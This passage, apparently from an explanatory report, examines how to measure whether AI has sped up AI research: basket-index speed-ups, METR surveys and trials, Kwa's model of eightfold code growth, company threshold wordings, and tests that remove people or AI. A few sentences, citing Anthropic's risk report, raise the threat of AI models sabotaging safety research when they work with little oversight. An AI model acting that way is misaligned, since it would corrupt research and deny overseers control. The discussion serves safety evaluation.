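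| How many times faster AI makes coding | Old-basket speed-up | Researcher uplift (equal Cobb-Douglas weights) | New-basket speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 50.5 |

Faster coding alone could not take this researcher past a twofold threshold on the old-basket measure, because even instant coding would leave five hours of other work. The new-basket measure has no such limit. A developer could still use both measures together. If the old-basket speed-up is above two, the researcher uplift is too, and if the new-basket speed-up is below two, so is the uplift. Otherwise, someone has to judge what the extra work is worth.

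The calculations also assume that the other five hours stay the same, which may be wrong. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) gives the example of someone who debugs more quickly when they wrote the code themselves, an effect that timing each task separately would miss. Suppose our researcher spends two of those five hours debugging, and debugging AI's code takes 50% longer. The old workload then takes 6.5 hours instead of 5.5, and the speed-up drops from 1.82 to 1.54.

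### Measuring more often

National statisticians have a partial remedy. Whelan (2000) explains in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data* that the US Department of Commerce switched in 1996 to an "ideal chain index" pioneered by Irving Fisher. Fisher's ideal index is the geometric mean of the old-basket and new-basket results, which is the square root of their product. For our researcher that gives 3.16, which matches the Cobb-Douglas answer exactly only because the two kinds of work have equal weight.

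"Chain" means comparing each period with the one just before it and multiplying the results. Suppose the tenfold improvement in coding comes in two equal steps of about 3.16 times each, and the developer measures after each step. The old-basket speed-up is 1.52 per step, or 2.31 overall, and the new-basket speed-up is 2.08 per step, or 4.33 overall. Measuring twice narrows the range from 1.82–5.5 to 2.31–4.33, and measuring more often would narrow it further. But the developer has to collect the data while the work is changing, because a mix of tasks from two years ago is hard to reconstruct.

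Without this kind of updating, growth can seem to accelerate when it hasn't. The FRBSF Economic Letter's *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* (2002) describes a hypothetical economy that makes 10% more computers every year and the same number of oranges. If each starts as half of the economy and statisticians keep using the first year's prices, measured growth is 5% at first. After 25 years it is more than 9%, because computers, still valued at their original high price, dominate the total. A developer that values each line of code at the hours it took to write in 2024 would make the same mistake.

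Broad task categories can hide a change in the mix too. METR discusses an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory (2025) that the Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by roughly 17%. People regularly used Claude for tasks that made up about 11% of work in a US government task list, and it seemed to cut the time for those tasks by 80%, a fivefold speed-up. Multiplying 0.11 by the natural logarithm of five gives the estimate. The 11% is based on the old mix of work, so the estimate might seem too low.

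METR thinks the estimate is probably too high. The fivefold speed-up was for the particular requests people brought to Claude, such as drafting a memo from material they supplied, but the calculation applied it to every memo, letter and report in the same category. Within that category, people may have shifted towards the tasks Claude does fastest. A frozen list with an entry as broad as "writing code" would have the same flaw.

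### Work that people do only because it is cheap

The new-basket measure is least reliable when AI leads people to take on work they would never have done by hand. METR calls a task of this kind a "Cadillac task" if it has little value and people do it only because AI has made it easy.

Cunningham and Whitfill describe how one of them began building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one at the first attempt. Earlier tools had also reduced the effort of programming, but not enough to make such apps worthwhile. Work that would have taken months now took minutes, which felt like an enormous gain in productivity. Yet he had done almost no personal programming before, which suggests the apps were never worth much to him.

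In economic terms, each task has a demand curve, which shows how much of it people would do depending on how long it takes. When the task gets faster, the benefit is the area under the curve between the old time and the new. The old-basket measure replaces that area with a rectangle based on how much of the task people used to do, and the new-basket measure bases the rectangle on how much they do now. People used to do almost none of a Cadillac task and now do a lot, so the new-basket rectangle can exceed the true benefit by an arbitrarily large factor.

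A report on a survey by METR (2026) gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week making a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. If AI has no effect on the other 36 hours, the week's work would have taken 156 hours without it, so the new-basket speed-up is 3.9 and the old-basket speed-up is one. The academic chose to make the website when it took four hours but not earlier, when it would have taken 120, which shows that it was worth at least four hours of ordinary work but less than 120. The time records cannot narrow this wide range.

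People at AI companies commonly use AI for work they would not otherwise have done, and much of it may be useful. In an August 2025 survey of its engineers and researchers, Anthropic found that such work made up 27% of what they did with Claude. It included nice-to-have interactive dashboards, but also tests, documentation and exploratory research. About 8.6% of Claude Code tasks fixed "papercuts", the staff's term for small annoyances they would normally have left alone. It would be wrong to count all of this work as worthless, since one exploratory experiment might change a project's direction, but equally wrong to value it at the hours it would have taken by hand.

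### What surveys, transcripts and trials measure

METR tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. Respondents estimated how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. They also answered three questions about value, including how many months they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them.

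The median answer was 3 for speed and between 1.4 and 2 for value, depending on the question. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, though METR was surprised that it wasn't larger. By these medians, the typical respondent had passed a twofold threshold on speed but had at best just reached it on value.

The reported levels are less trustworthy than the difference between them. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusual views of AI. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two of the value questions. Two of them had public work that METR could examine, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about METR's early 2025 trial, in which developers overestimated AI's effect on their speed by about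 40 percentage points.

METR recommends that AI companies ask about value, and survey managers or productivity researchers rather than the people doing the work. It also suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys have been thinking about their current mix of tasks, which would push their answers towards the new-basket figure. Anthropic's March 2026 poll was worded to exclude extra projects, which should have guarded against this.

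Records of people working with AI avoid the problems of memory, but they still cover the new basket of tasks. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts of each session. METR compared that with the time the staff had spent, estimated by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed a message.

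The time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold, and METR treats these as soft upper limits on the true uplift. In a small sample of one employee's work, tasks that would not have been done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time. The transcripts also leave out everything people did without Claude Code. For example, someone with a fourfold time saving on four hours of coding and no saving on four hours of meetings would do 20 hours' work in eight hours, a 2.5-fold speed-up overall.

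Randomised trials tend to err in the opposite direction. In METR's trials, developers propose tasks and METR randomly decides which ones they may use AI for. METR (2026) reported that by early 2026, 30% to 50% of the developers were holding back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. Others would not take part, even at $50 an hour. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks and people where AI made the most difference, and METR concluded that its estimate was probably too low. Random assignment cannot produce a single correct speed-up if AI affects which tasks people bring to the trial.

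### Kwa's estimate from eight times the code

In a July 2026 note, METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried to infer researcher uplift from Anthropic's report that code merged per contributor had risen eightfold, rather than by asking people how much faster they were. Kwa argues that the amount of code people choose to produce is evidence of its value, because they could have spent the time on other work.

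The simplest version is a Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = q_n^β × q_o^(1−β)

Y is research output, q_n is the amount of code, and q_o is the amount of other work. It is easiest to measure all three relative to their levels before AI, so that each starts at 1. β is the share of time people spent on coding before AI. Kwa sets it at 0.5, roughly the median of what people thought reasonable when asked. If AI helps only with coding, people in this model keep dividing their time as before, so q_o stays at 1. The researcher uplift, U, is then

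U = M^β

where M is the factor by which the amount of code has risen. Eight to the power of 0.5 is 2.83.

A Cobb-Douglas function fixes how easily code can stand in for other work. To vary that, Kwa uses a function with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

Y = [β q_n^ρ + (1−β) q_o^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

σ is the elasticity of substitution, and ρ is a convenient way of writing it. When σ is close to 0, more code is almost useless without more of the other work, and vice versa. When σ is large, one can easily replace the other. Setting σ to 1 gives the Cobb-Douglas function again.

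If people divide their time in the most productive way, two equations follow:

U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Here g is the factor by which AI multiplies the code a person produces per hour of coding. Nobody outside Anthropic knows g, but M is 8, so the two equations give both g and U for any value of σ. With σ = 2 and β = 0.5, for example, the equations become U = (g + 1)/2 and 8 = g²/U, which give g = 4.8 and U = 2.91.

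Three rows of Kwa's table show how little the answer changes:

| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Increase in code per hour of coding, g | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift, U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1.0 | 8.0 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2.0 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, people soon have as much as they need and spend less time coding. They could then have produced eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster, and they gain by spending the time saved on other work. If code is a good substitute, people spend most of their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up per hour is enough to produce the same amount. The two effects nearly cancel out.

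We would learn less from knowing how much faster coding had become than from knowing how much code people produced. If AI made coding ten times as fast, the same equations would give an uplift of 2.3 when σ is 0.5 and 5.5 when σ is 2. Kwa therefore prefers to start from the amount of code, provided that people divide their time sensibly.

### How far the estimate can be trusted

The narrow range is partly a coincidence. Kwa shows that σ has almost no effect on the result when M is near e², or about 7.4, which is close to eight, but that it matters at other values. Anthropic's later securities filing put daily code per engineer at over 45 times the 2024 level. With M = 45, the equations give an uplift of 3.7 when σ is 0.5 and 12.2 when σ is 2, so by the autumn of 2026 the method would have given a much less precise answer than it did for the spring.

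The result also depends heavily on β, the share of people's time that coding took before AI. In the Cobb-Douglas version, an eightfold increase in code gives an uplift of 4.3 if that share was 70%, 2 if it was a third, and 1.9 if it was 30%. Kwa says β is very uncertain, and the self-reports in the 2024 interviews do not settle it. A developer using this method needs a record of how people spent their time before AI changed it.

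Another simplification is that all code benefits equally from AI. In a further version of the model, Kwa splits code into low-stakes and high-stakes work and assumes that AI helps much less with high-stakes work. If 70% of coding time used to go on low-stakes code, AI would have to make that code 13.8 times as fast to write and high-stakes code 2.4 times as fast, and the uplift would be 2.39. The uplift ranges from 2.33 to 2.66 across the shares Kwa finds plausible.

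Kwa considers three ways the true figure could still be below two. The first is that AI may write more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a rough central estimate of 1.83. Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.83 leaves about 4.4 times as much code, and the model with two kinds of code then gives an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. Code per person was already 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, when AI was writing most of it, and it more than tripled over the next two quarters without the models becoming much wordier.

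Much of the new code may also be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one check. The models already allow for some of this, because in them each extra line of code is worth less than the one before. Subtracting all the low-value code from the eightfold figure before using the models would therefore discount some of that code twice.

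The remaining possibility is that people divide their time badly. They may write more code because it has become fun or because their employer counts it. This would undermine the method, which uses people's choices to estimate what code is worth. Someone who believed that code was useless without more of the other work could conclude from the same eightfold increase that researchers were wasting their time.

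Kwa thinks coding agents alone have probably more than doubled researcher uplift at Anthropic, with a central estimate of about 2.5. The true figure could be higher, since the models include no help from AI outside coding. If AI made other work 1.3 times as productive, the Cobb-Douglas estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. The central estimate is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April that AI was well short of doubling the pace of the company's progress, because that pace depends on computing power as well as researchers.

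Others at METR disagree with the note. Nate Rush accepts that a twofold uplift is plausible but objects to drawing such a strong conclusion from a single measure. Rush argues that if AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, that would be an uplift of about 1.6. Rush is more worried about which employees the average covers, since an increase in coding by people outside research would be weak evidence about research.

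Both sides' assumptions are plausible, so the eightfold figure alone cannot show whether Anthropic had passed a twofold threshold. The company could settle part of the disagreement with data it already has. It could take samples of code written by people and by AI, remove every line that does not affect what the program does, and compare how much is left. It could also check what share of their time its researchers still spend coding. A share near 17% would suggest that other work was holding them back, while a share near 83% would suggest either that code was a good substitute for other work or that they were writing more code than they should.

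## Writing the threshold as a job that AI could fill

Measuring a speed-up requires deciding what each kind of work is worth. A fixed-role threshold avoids that decision because it is met when AI could take over a researcher's whole job. If AI could do that, nobody would need to know how the researcher divided the day between coding and other work.

A job also comes with access and trust, which measures of productivity leave out. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers how likely AI models would be to cause serious harm through sabotage inside a company, for instance by tampering with safety research. Anthropic would consider this very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people reviewed it heavily. If models routinely handled important technical work with very little oversight, as senior staff do, Anthropic would consider it "highly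 plausible". A threshold that names a job could therefore warn of this danger even if research had not sped up.

### What the wording has to settle

"AI can do a researcher's job" does not specify which job, at which date, at what cost or with how much supervision, or whether AI has to replace one person or everyone.

The choice of job matters because AI is much better at some parts of research than others. A new researcher mostly carries out experiments that someone else has chosen, while a research director decides which experiments are worth the computing power. Claude in 2026 was good at carrying out experiments but much worse than people at choosing goals, so it was far closer to filling the new researcher's job than the director's.

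If the threshold does not specify a date, people will usually compare AI with the researcher's current job, which keeps shifting towards work that AI cannot yet do. Suppose that each year AI learns to do 70% of the remaining tasks in the January 2025 job. It can do 70% of that job after one year, 91% after two and 97% after three. Meanwhile, researchers hand those tasks over to AI and fill the time with work it cannot do. Each time the job changes, AI can again do almost none of it, so AI might never pass a test based on the current job.

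Fixing the date solves that problem, but after a few years nobody does the old job, so there is no one to compare AI with. A developer that wants to use the January 2025 job as its threshold needs to save evidence of that job while people still remember it. This could include the assignments new researchers received in their first six months, the work they produced and records of how much help they needed.

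Whether an AI system meets the threshold can depend on its cost as well as its ability. If a researcher costs $500,000 a year and an AI system that does the same work costs $2 million, the system passes a test that allows up to five times the cost of a person but fails one that requires equal cost. If the price of computing fell, the system could suddenly pass the stricter test without becoming more capable. A cost limit makes sense if the worry is that AI will replace researchers in large numbers. But a company that cannot hire enough good researchers might pay ten times the cost of a person for an AI system that does the same work and can run all night.

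Supervision is easy to overlook because human employees need it too. If a manager spends two hours a week guiding each new researcher, an AI system that needs the same two hours has filled the job. A system that needs 20 hours has not filled it, because two of them would take up the manager's whole week. Requiring AI to work with no guidance would hold it to a stricter standard than the company applies to people.

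The number of people AI must replace matters less at the bottom of the hierarchy than at the top. A model that can fill one entry-level post can probably fill a hundred, because the company can run more copies. Replacing the whole staff is much harder, because AI must be able to do every job, including the one it does worst. If AI could replace only 990 of a company's 1,000 researchers, it would not meet that threshold.

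If AI took over everything except designing experiments, each of the hypothetical research team's projects would need 20 hours of human work instead of 100. With enough computing power, the team could finish five times as many projects, even though AI still could not replace the team.

### How companies and forecasters have worded it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set a threshold at AI that could do the whole job of an "entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. "Remote-only" limits the job to work a person could do through a computer.

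Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold that is met if the company's models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers, at up to five times the cost. A sufficiently large acceleration in AI progress would also meet it. This version took effect on 8 July, and Zinner still treated it as current in November. The substitution test was already in version 3.1, from April, according to *Autonomy Threat Models*, an outside summary of Anthropic's risk assessments.

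OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets its "High" level for AI self-improvement at the point where a model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. This is close to a threshold for researcher uplift. For example, if such an assistant would have doubled a researcher's output in 2024, the threshold is an uplift of two. OpenAI's wording has the advantage of fixing the baseline at 2024, so it does not move as researchers come to rely on AI.

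The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets a threshold that AI meets if it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. "Any team" is ambiguous. If it means at least one team, AI could meet the threshold by replacing the team whose work is most routine. If it means whichever team someone names, meeting the threshold is nearly as hard as replacing the whole staff.

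The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario, uses jobs as forecasting milestones, so reaching one does not oblige anyone to act. Its 2025 definition of a "superhuman coder" required that a company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it had research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. That is at least 900 times the coding capacity of the existing staff. The group later adopted a less extreme milestone, the "automated coder", which could replace a project's entire coding staff. Its "superhuman AI researcher" must also do the rest of the best researchers' job, including deciding which experiments to run. Having separate milestones for coding and research allows for a long period in which AI does all the coding and people still choose the research direction.

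The differences are easiest to see with an imaginary AI system. It can write any code and run any experiment that a researcher specifies, and it works as fast as a good engineer, but it cannot choose research projects. It needs no more guidance than a new employee and costs four times as much.

| Wording | Date of the job | Cost limit | Does the imaginary system meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025: one entry-level researcher | None given | None given | Yes, if AI may have the guidance a new employee gets |
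| Anthropic, July 2026: all research scientists and engineers | None given | Five times the cost of people | No, because people still have to choose the projects |
| OpenAI, 2025: an assistant for every researcher | 2024 | None given | Probably |
| Google DeepMind, 2025: any team improving AI | None given | Roughly the same as people | No, because it costs too much |
| AI Futures Project: superhuman coder | None given | 5% of the company's computing power | No, because it is too slow |
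| AI Futures Project: superhuman AI researcher | None given | Not needed to decide this case | No, because it cannot choose projects |

A developer could therefore announce that this system had crossed a threshold for automated research, or that it was far from one, without misstating what it could do.

### What happened to the entry-level test

The entry-level test dates from October 2024, when it was one of two ways to meet a single threshold for AI research. In March 2025 Anthropic split the two into separate thresholds, with the entry-level job as the lower one and a dramatic acceleration in progress as the higher one. If a model crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic had to protect it from theft by most attackers other than states. The company also had to write a case identifying the main risks from models pursuing the wrong goals and explaining how it had reduced them. Anthropic's best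 model already had the required security by February 2026, so the written case was the main new obligation.

Testing a model on everything an employee does would be slow, so Anthropic instead used a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. If a model could not do these tasks, the company would conclude that it could not do the job either. Failing is good evidence that a model cannot do the job, but passing does not show that it can.

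By early 2026 the shortcut was no longer much use. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a very wide margin of error, and most of Anthropic's own tests of autonomous work had saturated. Anthropic's 2025 policy also required the company to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it.

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, described in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could, within three months, become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher (L4 at Anthropic). Respondents could assume modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it take actions and keep track of its work.

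Five of the 16 did not initially choose the answer that implied the least risk. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been "forecasting an easier or different threshold" or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic concluded that none of the participants thought Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no clear answer.

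METR's most serious criticism of the question was that the lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". People who put the chance at 0.1% and at 49% would both have chosen it, so the answers were a poor basis for calling a risk very low. METR also doubted that employees could judge the limits of a model they had not used for long.

METR considered several other problems minor. The survey's introduction described it to staff as one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" a higher safety level, and the question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Both could have nudged people towards a reassuring answer. The follow-up could have done the same, because Anthropic contacted only people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think that anyone came under strong pressure, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Even a polite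 follow-up can skew the result if it goes to only one side, because nobody would have found out if any of the other 11 had misread the question in the opposite direction.

The sample was also small. If 15 employees chosen at random from a large staff all say no, as many as 18% of the staff could still say yes, at 95% confidence. METR recommended using a larger sample and neutral wording, and either offering an answer such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage. It also wanted Anthropic to report how much access each respondent had to the model.

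METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests and on the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model had automated a whole field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication but allowed it to appear without redactions.

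The survey also shows a problem with the threshold itself. Some of the five respondents apparently answered a different question from the one Anthropic meant to ask, even though they worked there and presumably knew entry-level researchers. The threshold did not say which year's entry-level researcher it meant, and by then new researchers were using Claude for much of their work, so one respondent could have pictured someone writing code by hand and another someone managing agents.

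On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had determined Opus 4.6 did not cross the entry-level threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 the same day as the announcement. This was a reasonable way round the difficulty, because Anthropic did much of the work that crossing the threshold would have required, but only had to judge whether a new model was better than an old one, which is much easier.

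Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the entry-level test. Anthropic gave a broader reason for the rewrite, saying that safety depends on what several developers do, not on one company alone. Anthropic might therefore have dropped the test even if it had been easy to apply. But its removal left the policy without an early threshold for automated research, and version 3.4 acknowledges that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

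In the February risk report, Anthropic still used the old job as evidence, arguing that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research as a whole because it could not easily replace an entry-level researcher. That inference is sound if automating research means replacing the staff, because a model that cannot do the junior job cannot do all the jobs. METR objected that the inference does not rule out a dramatic acceleration. Progress could become much faster if AI wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results, even if people kept control of the overall direction.

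Anthropic's descriptions of Opus 4.6 also show how much the assessment of a model depends on which job the threshold names. In the same month, the company found it hard to rule out that the model could do an entry-level researcher's work and described it as "far from" fully automating research in key fields.

### Replacing the whole staff

People have disagreed much less about the whole-staff test. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, but it sometimes misread subtle instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. A person who made these mistakes might still be a useful junior researcher, but would be a bad choice to run a research programme.

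In September, Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 that the model remained "well below" the company's human researchers and engineers. In November, as Zinner reports, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to being able to substitute for all of them.

Anthropic has some test scores to support these judgements, but they are hard to interpret. Mowshowitz lists results from a test of how well models can substitute for the company's researchers: 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased model called Model 2. Mythos 5 scored lower than the earlier Mythos Preview, although METR found that Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview on hard software tasks. There is no obvious way to convert any of these scores into the number of researchers a model could replace.

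Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls such judgements "a function of vibes", because the company collects a lot of data and then decides whether a slightly better model has met the threshold. He disagrees with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold for automated research, but he begins with METR's estimate of how much research at Anthropic had sped up, which concerns the other half of the threshold.

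Anthropic's 10 November announcement that it had met the threshold also relied on that other half. The whole-staff test alone would have given no warning, because its result throughout 2026 was that AI could not replace the staff. That was probably correct, but it would have been just as correct in 2023.

### Imagining the company without its people

Ajeya Cotra suggests asking how much progress would slow if the people doing AI research disappeared, instead of asking whether AI can do their jobs. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra considers AI research fully automated if the leading AI company's rate of progress on relevant benchmarks would fall by less than 25% after it fired all its technical staff. Cotra calls the figure "pretty arbitrary".

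Three other milestones use the same idea. AI reaches adequacy when it can make some progress with no people, however slowly. It reaches parity when removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the people would. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would speed up progress, because working with them would take more time than it saved.

In farming, removing the people would still cut output by 100%, since tractors and harvesters would stand idle. Removing the machines would probably cut it by well over 90%. The two losses total more than 100% because people and machines each make the other more productive. For the same reason, AI can be extremely valuable to a research company and still fall short of adequacy.

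The table gives invented figures for a company at five stages. In each row, 100 is the progress the company makes with people and AI together.

| Progress with people only | Progress with AI only | Slowdown without AI | Slowdown without people | Milestone reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 50% | 100% | None |
| 40 | 5 | 60% | 95% | Adequacy |
| 20 | 30 | 80% | 70% | Parity |
| 10 | 80 | 90% | 20% | Cotra's full automation |
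| 5 | 105 | 95% | None, as progress is 5% faster | Supremacy |

Cotra thinks AI has probably not reached adequacy in AI research, because if teams of AI agents replaced everyone, they would probably get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But Cotra would not be completely shocked if AI had already reached adequacy. Cotra expects it within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years after that, and supremacy within another year.

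Removal tests have an advantage over a job description because nobody has to list what people do. If researchers stop coding and start checking agents, the test measures how much the checking contributes. Losing the people who do the checking will make little difference if it is a formality.

However, the result can stay the same while the work changes a great deal. In 2024, removing the researchers would have stopped progress because nobody would have written the code or run the experiments, while today it would stop the hypothetical team's progress because nobody would design the experiments or direct the agents. The slowdown is 100% both times, even though AI has taken over work that used to fill 70% of the team's time. A threshold based on removing people would not reflect this change until AI was close to working alone.

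People may also be contributing more than "full automation" suggests, even if research would slow by less than 25% without them. In the simple model from Cotra's earlier post, the speed of research is proportional to the square root of labour, so progress at 75% of the original speed needs only 0.75², or 56%, of the original labour. People could therefore be supplying 44% of the company's effective research labour even though their departure would slow progress by only 25%.

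The main difficulty is that no company will fire its researchers to test how much it needs them. Cotra expects adequacy to be especially hard to notice, because nobody would hand research over to AI that could barely do it.

Even as a thought experiment, the test needs more detail. If the staff left overnight, agents might fail because they lacked a password or advice that nobody had written down. With six months' notice, the staff could write instructions and build tools that kept the agents going much longer. The result also depends on when it is measured, since models already in training could keep benchmark scores rising for a while after the staff left. The company would also have to define "technical staff". If the people who direct the agents were called managers, they would stay, and AI would look more independent than it was.

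Removing the AI is more practical. A company could switch off its agents for a few randomly chosen teams and measure how much less they produced. This would also measure researcher uplift, because if AI doubles a team's output, removing it should halve that output. But the measured effect would be too small if the interruption was short and people saved their hardest tasks until the agents came back. It could be too large if the interruption was long and people had forgotten how to work without them. METR had trouble persuading developers to give up AI even for single tasks, so many researchers would probably object.

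### Leaving AI alone with a project

A less drastic test removes people from one project for a set period. METR used this kind of standard when it judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects "spanning multiple weeks". Such a standard is more informative than a judgment about whether AI could fill a job, because it specifies how long the AI would have to keep working.

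A developer could turn this into a threshold by listing the projects its teams were about to start and drawing 20 at random. AI agents and a team of people using AI would do each project separately, with the same goals, data and computing power. The agents would work for four weeks without human input. Reviewers would then compare the two sets of results without knowing which was which. The threshold might read: "AI can run a research project when reviewers rate its results at least as highly as the team's on at least 10 of the 20 projects."

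Without random selection, the result could depend on whether the chosen projects suited AI. Claude agents did far better than two human researchers in the April 2026 experiment, but people had chosen a problem with a clear numerical score. Even with random selection, twenty projects is a small sample. An AI with a true success rate of 40% would have about a one in four chance of succeeding on at least 10 by luck, so a developer might want to repeat the test before acting on a narrow pass.

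How long the test runs partly determines which job it represents. An agent might be able to work from good instructions for a week, much as a new employee would. Over three months, some of the original ideas would fail and the agents would have to decide what to try instead. Over a year, they would need to choose new projects, which is closer to a director's job. A developer could start with a one-week test and lengthen it each time AI passed. This would give earlier warning than waiting for AI to replace the whole staff.

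"Without human input" should still allow people to monitor the work and stop it if necessary, as long as they do not answer questions or suggest ideas. Unsupervised agents with access to a company's systems are one of the dangers these thresholds are supposed to guard against. The developer would have to record every intervention and count a project as a failure if someone had rescued it.

Success on a few projects would not show that AI could run the company. The agents would be using computers that people maintained and ideas from other teams, so their results might get worse if AI replaced every team. The developer could test this by giving AI several connected projects and requiring the agents to rely on one another's results. That would cost more and carry more risk, but it would come closer to answering Cotra's question, and the developer would not have to fire its staff.

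## Writing the threshold as a rate of AI progress

A threshold on the rate of AI progress is met when AI has sped up the improvement of AI models by a stated factor, regardless of who does which tasks. Developers already test every new model, so they can check with fairly little extra work whether their models are improving faster than before. Running twenty research projects twice, once with people and once without, would take a developer months.

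The threshold has to specify a measure of capability, a baseline rate of progress, a multiple of that rate, and how much of the increase AI must have caused. It might read: "AI research has accelerated when our models' scores on a named index rise twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, and AI's work on research accounts for most of the increase."

### Measuring progress with a capability index

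A single benchmark is a poor measure of progress over several years, because models saturate it. An index combines many benchmarks, so the harder ones can still show improvement after models saturate the easier ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works this way, and Anthropic has its own version, AECI.

The method comes from the statistics of school exams. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematical ability. The chance, P, that a model answers a question correctly is

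P = 1 / [1 + e^(−a(θ − b))]

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 0.2 and the difficulty is 140, a model with an ability of 130 has about a 12% chance of answering correctly, and a model at 150 has about an 88% chance. The ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores at once, which makes it possible to compare two models that took different tests. The units are arbitrary. On Epoch AI's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

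The rate of progress is the slope of a line through the scores of successive models. To test whether the slope had changed, Epoch AI tried eight curves, including a straight line, a line with one bend, and separate lines for reasoning models and other models. (Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before they answer.) Epoch AI fitted each curve to the scores up to a certain date, checked how well it predicted scores over the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. Testing the curves on later scores guards against choosing one that bends only to fit random variation.

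Progress had clearly accelerated on three of the four measures Epoch AI studied, including the ECI. Two separate lines gave the best predictions, and the line for reasoning models rose roughly two to three times as fast as the other. Several other curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise rate. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It came from a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

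Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models, which arrived in 2024. At that time, AI still wrote very little of the code at companies such as Anthropic. A new way of training models can therefore double the rate of progress without any automation of research, so a threshold also needs a test of what caused the change. The three measures that accelerated focus on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and progress may have been slower elsewhere.

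The result can also depend on where the analyst puts the bend. For example, a developer might release a model every four months, with scores of 140, 145, 150, 155 and 165. Scores for the first four models rise at 15 points a year. If the bend is at the fourth model, the new rate is 30 points a year, double the old one. If it is at the third, the new rate is 22.5 points a year, only 1.5 times the old one. The last model might also be a one-off jump, after which progress returns to its old pace, and the analyst would need scores from later models to tell.

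A more basic objection is that rates of change are meaningful only if the intervals on the scale are consistent, as *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI, points out. A rise from 10°C to 20°C is the same amount of warming as a rise from 20°C to 30°C, but it is much less clear that ten points on a capability index represent the same improvement at 130 as at 150. If each point above 150 represented half as much real improvement as a point below it, the index could rise twice as fast without any change in the pace of progress.

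### What "double the rate" means

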